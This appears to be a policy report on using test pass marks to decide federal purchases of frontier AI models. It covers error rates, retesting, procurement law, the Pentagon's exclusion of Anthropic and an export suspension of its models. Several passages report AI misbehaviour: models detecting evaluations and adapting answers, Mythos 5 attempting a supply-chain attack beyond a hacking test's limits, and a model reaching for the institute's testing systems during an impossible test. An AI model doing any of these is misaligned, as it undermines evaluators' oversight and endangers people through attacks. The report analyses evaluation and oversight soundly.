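The scores would help an agency choose a programming assistant. To judge safety from the hacking scores, someone would have to set a maximum score. At 50%, only GPT-5.5 would fail, and at 40%, Opus 4.6 would fail too. The scores don't justify choosing one limit over the other, because they don't establish how much damage an attacker could do with each model. DeepSeek's model would pass at both limits, although Congress has restricted the company's AI in defence and intelligence work for other reasons.

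The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the pass mark. The four models' scores span eight percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and 37 on PortBench. If an agency required a score of at least 70% for software work, all four would qualify on SWE-Bench Verified, but only GPT-5.5 would qualify on PortBench.

CAISI's earlier evaluations of Chinese models were also comparisons. NIST measured DeepSeek's 2025 models against American ones and later compared Kimi K2 Thinking with both. Such comparisons show which models are ahead, but not whether a model is safe enough to buy.

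### How many models a test would get wrong

Suppose developers submit 20 models, two of which are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of acceptable ones. On average, the results would be:

> Dangerous models that fail: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6
>
> Acceptable models that fail: 18 × 0.10 = 1.8
>
> Dangerous models that pass: 2 × 0.20 = 0.4

In total, 3.4 models fail, and slightly more than half of those are false fails, or acceptable models that the test rejects. The 0.4 dangerous models that pass are false passes. A pass is still useful evidence for the agency, since only 2.4% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 10% of all those submitted.

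The rarer dangerous models are, the larger the share of failed models that are acceptable. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the same test would fail about one model in ten, and more than nine in ten of the failed models would be acceptable.

An agency can change the mix of errors by moving the pass mark. The table assumes that the scores of dangerous and acceptable models follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width:

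| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Acceptable models cleared | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 98% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Original | 80% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Strict | 95% | 68% | 5.8 | 0.1 |

Moving from the original mark to the strict one prevents 0.3 false passes but adds about four false fails, and only a better test would reduce both kinds of error. The strict mark is therefore worth using only if a false pass does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false fail. A false pass might well be that harmful if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if the danger is a bad summary of public comments.

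The percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, CAISI would need to run its tests on many models it already knew to be dangerous or acceptable.

A false fail does much less harm under an access-only condition. CAISI would send 3.4 warnings, 1.8 of them unnecessary, and network defenders would waste some time, but no developer would lose a contract. CAISI would also not have to choose a pass mark. It could report that a model had completed an attack in three of ten attempts, and an agency could decide what that meant for its own network.

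False passes remain a problem under either condition, because defenders get no warning about the 0.4 dangerous models that the test misses on average. Defenders may also start to ignore warnings if half of them are unnecessary.

### Models that recognise tests

The example also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell tests from real use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but its good behaviour in the test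 is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when testers want to know what the model will choose to do, such as whether it will respect limits on its access. The likely error is that a dangerous model passes. If recognising the test halved the catch rate in the example to 40%, an average of 1.2 of the two dangerous models would pass, up from 0.4.

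Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models that went beyond the limits of UK AISI's hacking test in July 2026. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches people through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agency can therefore trust a fail more than a pass, which is a problem for a contract condition that clears models because they passed.

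Cheating can cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI describes a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. During the test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The institute uses an automated monitor to count such attempts, but treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

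Agencies could rely less on tests before purchase and monitor models more closely in use. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### METR's October review

When tests can't settle a question, evaluators have to use their judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

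Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

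An agency could read this as a pass, because the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, or as a fail, because the evidence did not rule out the danger. A contract would have to specify which reading applies. Even a pass might not last long, since the main reason for it would disappear as Anthropic's models became more capable.

### When a model has to be tested again

A test result applies to the version tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. OpenAI's blueprint does not suggest how large a change should trigger a new test. One workable rule would be to repeat the capability and safeguard tests when a developer trains the model further or gives it powerful new tools, and only the safeguard test when the developer changes a filter. Developers may adjust filters every week, so the agency would need a quick automated test for small changes.

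The agency can't rely entirely on developers to report changes, because they can't report a lapse they don't know about. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier and that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A safeguard result can also go out of date when someone publishes a new jailbreak, even if the developer has changed nothing. The agency could rerun 100 safeguard questions each month on the version its staff use, and let every pass expire after six months.

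Retesting also gives a developer another chance to pass by luck. If a dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of passing each test, a developer that submits it three times has a 49% chance of at least one pass. The contract should therefore require evidence of a repair before a second test, and the testers should consider all the results together.

### The comparison with aviation and medicine

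Supporters of a pass mark can reply that aviation and medicine rely on imperfect tests too. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded it in 2019. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators continued to require approval after both failures. Doing without a pass mark doesn't avoid errors either, because agencies will still buy models, and some may be dangerous.

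This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect test, but aviation and drug regulators have advantages that CAISI lacks. Some of their tests closely resemble the event they worry about. Manufacturers of large airliners must show that a full load of passengers can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Drug trials can compare the number of heart attacks among patients who take a drug with the number among similar patients who don't. CAISI can't let a model help someone attack a real hospital, so it has to judge the danger from puzzles and simulated networks.

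Those regulators can also check their standards against decades of crashes and side effects. AI testers have far fewer cases to learn from, so they can't say with much confidence how much more dangerous a model is if it solves 46% of hacking puzzles instead of 32%.

A wing can't recognise a test, and a pill normally has the same ingredients after approval as before. Manufacturers need permission for major changes to either. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when evaluators don't know about a change. During development, Boeing altered the plane's flight-control software to work at lower speeds. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived federal evaluators about this software, which was involved in both crashes.

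Some AI tests have more of these advantages. An agency can hide hostile instructions in a document, give it to an AI assistant on a copy of the agency's own network, and count how often the assistant obeys. The test closely resembles a real attack, and staff can repeat it after every update and compare the results with incidents on the live network. An agency could defend a pass mark for obeying hidden instructions much more easily than one for loss of control.

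## Who would decide a failure, and on what legal authority

In an ordinary federal purchase, the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and end contracts, would decide whether a model had failed a test. CAISI could supply the score and a private assessor could check it, but federal purchasing rules allow only government employees to award or terminate contracts. A company that loses business over the result can challenge the government's legal authority to make passing a condition of the contract.

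### What the government can require as a buyer

An agency can set requirements for its own purchases without a new law, but it has to justify them. Congress allows restrictive conditions in a solicitation only where the agency needs them or another law authorises them. An agency could easily justify requiring an AI assistant on its network to ignore hostile instructions hidden in documents, but it would have a harder time justifying a bioweapons test for the same assistant.

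A President who wanted one rule for every agency would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the President set policies that give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld President Carter's plan to deny contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The court required a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, between a purchasing policy and the goals of economy and efficiency, and found one because slower price rises would probably reduce what the government paid.

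Courts disagreed over whether the Covid-19 vaccine mandate stretched that link too far. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract term requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, which would reduce delays on federal projects. Three appeals courts upheld orders blocking the mandate for at least some of the plaintiffs. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing system, not of its contractors' workforces. The Fifth Circuit objected that a President could use the same argument to make contractors' employees lose weight. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but set its decision aside after Biden ended the requirement in May 2023, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

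Barring agencies from using failed models would probably survive even the stricter reading, because it concerns the quality of what the government buys. An agency that installs an assistant attackers can hijack pays for both the product and the clean-up. The President would need a longer argument to defend a condition on public release, namely that dangerous models on general sale lead to more attacks on agencies and their suppliers, which raise the cost of federal work. That argument is plausible, but so was the claim that sick workers delay federal projects, which courts taking the stricter reading found insufficient.

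Congress normally requires agencies to publish a purchasing policy for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect if the policy would significantly affect contractors. Officials can waive this requirement in urgent circumstances. They could introduce the condition more quickly through a class deviation than through a full rulemaking, but a developer could argue that they had done so to avoid the comment period.

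### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, a condition Congress had placed on funding for groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. The condition required the groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some feared that this would alienate people they needed to reach and restrict what they could say in work they paid for themselves. The Court held that the government can decide which activities its money supports, but can't use that money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

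The decision protects speech, so it doesn't forbid every condition on a contractor's wider business. It also concerned grants, not purchases. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a stronger claim than one that sells access to a closed model, since the Sixth Circuit treated computer source code as protected expression in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and selling access looks more like ordinary commerce.

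*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) is a closer precedent for a condition on commercial conduct. President Clinton had ordered officials to deny contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The administration said it was only choosing its suppliers, but the D.C. Circuit found that the order would regulate the behaviour of thousands of companies. The court struck the order down because federal labour law lets employers hire permanent replacements. No federal statute gives developers a similar right to release a model, so a release condition would not fail for the same reason, but the government would still have to defend the condition as regulation.

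A bar on government use avoids most of these problems because the agency controls its own computers. Requiring approval before public release, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, would give a developer grounds to object under the 1949 Act and perhaps the First Amendment.

### What a rejected bidder can do

A developer that thinks a pass mark is vague or needlessly strict has to object before bids are due, either by filing a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or by suing in the Court of Federal Claims. If it bids first and objects only after losing, it has usually waived the objection.

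After the award, a developer can still argue that the agency misapplied the standard or treated a rival more generously. GAO decides within 100 days, and a prompt protest normally pauses the contract, though the agency can override the pause for urgent reasons. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always follow its recommendations. The Court of Federal Claims can order the agency to stop. Both review whether the agency acted reasonably and followed its own solicitation, and neither will run the test again. A developer would therefore have a good case if the agency had promised to test the version with safeguards and then tested the one without.

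Only an actual or prospective bidder can bring such a case in the Court of Federal Claims. Percipient.ai, which makes image-analysis software, complained that an intelligence agency and its main contractor had failed to consider its product properly. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit held that the company couldn't sue because it had not been a bidder for the main contract. A frontier developer that sells through an integrator would probably face the same obstacle. The integrator could protest, but switching to another model might be cheaper.

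A company that has the contract can dispute a termination for cause. If it wins, the government usually has to treat the termination as one for convenience and pay for the work done. A developer has stronger rights when agencies refuse to deal with the whole company. Formal debarment requires notice and a chance to respond, and officials can't avoid those steps by rejecting every bid for the same reason. A contract should therefore make clear that a failed test bars only the model that failed.

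All these remedies depend on knowing the standard. A solicitation must tell bidders which factors will decide the award. An agency could put a classified pass mark in an annex for companies with security clearances, but a developer without cleared staff could not read it. In a protest involving ordinary trade secrets, outside lawyers can see the documents under a court order that bars them from sharing the contents with their clients. If the documents are classified, the lawyers also need a clearance, and the government decides who gets one.

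Secrecy can badly damage a contractor's case, as it did in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the two companies developing it. They replied that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth technology that they needed to do the work. The Supreme Court held that judges could not decide that defence without exposing state secrets, and left each side with the money it already held. If a developer lost a contract over a secret score, a court might likewise leave it without the contract.

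Congress has gone further for some security decisions. Under section 3252 of title 10, a law on Pentagon purchasing, officials can exclude a supplier and limit disclosure of their reasons. If they do both, neither GAO nor any court can review the exclusion in a bid protest. The Pentagon used section 3252 and a second law against Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),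 these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

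Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received a notice on 4 March but did not get the determination itself until 19 March.

Hegseth relied on section 3252 and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA refers to "any person". Neither easily supported Trump's government-wide ban. Lawfare pointed out that section 3252 applies only to the Defense Department. To use FASCSA across the government, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence would have had to issue their own orders, after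 an interagency process and 30 days' notice to Anthropic.

The boycott of Anthropic by military contractors had even less legal support. Mayer Brown (2026) advised that a FASCSA order does not stop a contractor from using an excluded product in work unrelated to its federal contracts. Government lawyers similarly conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude commercially and in other federal work under the section 3252 designation, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

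Congress assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, and the two courts reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the administration had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had failed to meet the definition in section 3252. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department had also kept negotiating for a contract after announcing the ban. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier.

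In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The fullest account of the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), comes from a small news site but quotes the judges at length.

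Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's every use of Claude. It also held that the late notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since responded and Hegseth had rejected its objections in June. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, and thought it did not cover a supplier that openly enforced limits on the use of its product.

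On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The FASCSA designation stands until the court acts.

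The case shows that officials can exclude a supplier under a broad security law without measuring anything, and that at least two judges will defer to them when they do. Anthropic did not fail a contract test, because nobody had set a score for it to meet.

Part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling would help an agency defend a testing condition. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. A developer that refused to give CAISI access would also be refusing a contract term.

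The majority's reading of "supply chain risk" could also mean that a repair that satisfies one agency counts against the developer at another. Suppose CAISI finds that a model writes attack code too readily, and the developer adds a filter. A military unit that wanted the code might say that the developer had changed the product to deny the unit a function.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The Commerce Department acted even faster on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours. According to a letter from five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the controls entirely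 on 30 June.

According to Sexton, the directive came after another company found a jailbreak and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Officials had not systematically compared Fable with its rivals. Since UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, a single jailbreak is poor evidence that one model is worse than the others. Sexton also notes that the administration never said what had changed to make Fable safe enough to restore.

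The senators accepted that officials may have been responding to a real danger. They asked the administration what standard it used, which officials made the decision, and how a company could see the evidence, reply to it and appeal. They also asked about changes that officials request informally while a company faces an export restriction. An official who can switch off a product overnight has great power in a private negotiation, even without putting a demand in writing.

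A developer is unlikely to get ordinary court review of such an order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that its decision was unreasonable.

The directive was not a contract test either, because it applied to customers who had nothing to do with federal purchasing and enforced no published pass mark. A contract could not have prevented it, because a purchasing agency's promise does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers.

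### Who controls the testers

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both helps set the classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so its director would be designating Anthropic's models while the department was fighting the company in court.

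The August framework is still unpublished, so it is hard to tell whether officials follow their own rules. In September, groups ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity complained to Trump in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public.

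CAISI has moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News cited two former officials who said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

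Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more attention and money, which it badly needs. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because CAISI's public reports stopped in June. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials behind that halt.

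Pressure on the testers matters less under an access-only condition, because no company would lose a contract over a distorted finding alone, though the finding would still mislead network defenders. Under a pass-fail condition, that pressure could decide who wins federal business, and it might as easily help a favoured company as hurt a disfavoured one.

### Ways to limit the decision-maker

Recusal, which Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May, is the simplest protection. Applied strictly during Anthropic's lawsuit, it would disqualify the entire Defense Department, including the NSA, so the government would need to name a substitute in advance. But recusal doesn't prevent pressure from the White House, so moving the review to another department may not help a company the White House is angry with.

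The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres would be independent of developers because their government agreements restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already has contracts with them. For a developer in a dispute with the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory might be a better choice. Either assessor should send its findings to the developer and the agency at the same time, which would make it harder for an official to change them unnoticed.

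A published standard with a classified annex would let bidders see most of the rules. The agency could publish the risks it tests for, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the appeals procedure, and keep the exact prompts and any working attack code in the annex. If a model failed, the agency would have to give the developer an unclassified summary and show the rest to the developer's cleared staff or lawyers. This works well when only the questions are sensitive, but badly when the pass mark itself is secret, as it is under Executive Order 14409, because a summary that leaves out the pass mark can't explain why the model failed.

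Two proposals in Congress concern a much larger power, stopping a model altogether. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, a licensed private auditor that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even during development. Sexton objects that this leaves the final decision to a political appointee and allows time to pass while the model may already be in use. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed in August for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on keeping models contained.

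A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would require more proof before the government could block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In June, Anthropic had offered a court's involvement as one option among several. Politico published the draft in October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft also would not require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the one on overriding state laws.

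A judge would require officials to produce evidence and let the developer answer it, which neither Hegseth nor the Commerce Department did before acting against Anthropic. Federal courts can issue temporary orders within a day in an emergency, so the delay need not be long. The standard of proof is a more serious drawback, because a model that gave hackers substantial help would stay on sale if officials could not show that a catastrophe was imminent.

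The existing and proposed powers differ in who decides and what that person has to show:

| Power | Who decides | What officials must show | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark in a contract | Contracting officer | The model missed the score in the solicitation | The award, or that agency's use |
| FASCSA exclusion, as used against Anthropic | Defense Secretary | A risk that someone could manipulate the product | Use by the department, and by contractors in its work |
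| Export directive, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | No public standard | Foreign nationals' access, and in practice everyone's |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Commerce Secretary | An auditor has found an imminent catastrophic risk | Use, release and some development |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | An imminent catastrophic risk | The model |

A court hearing makes sense before the government takes a product away from every customer, but it would be excessive when an agency wants to stop using a chatbot, since the agency can already terminate the contract for convenience. The contract could provide a quicker process for barring a model from government use. If CAISI reported a failure on 1 June, the agency could switch the model off that day and send the developer the score, the version tested and a summary of the evidence. The developer would have ten working days to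 reply or ask for a retest. An official with no part in any dispute with the company would then decide in writing by the end of the month, and the developer could challenge that decision like any other under the contract.
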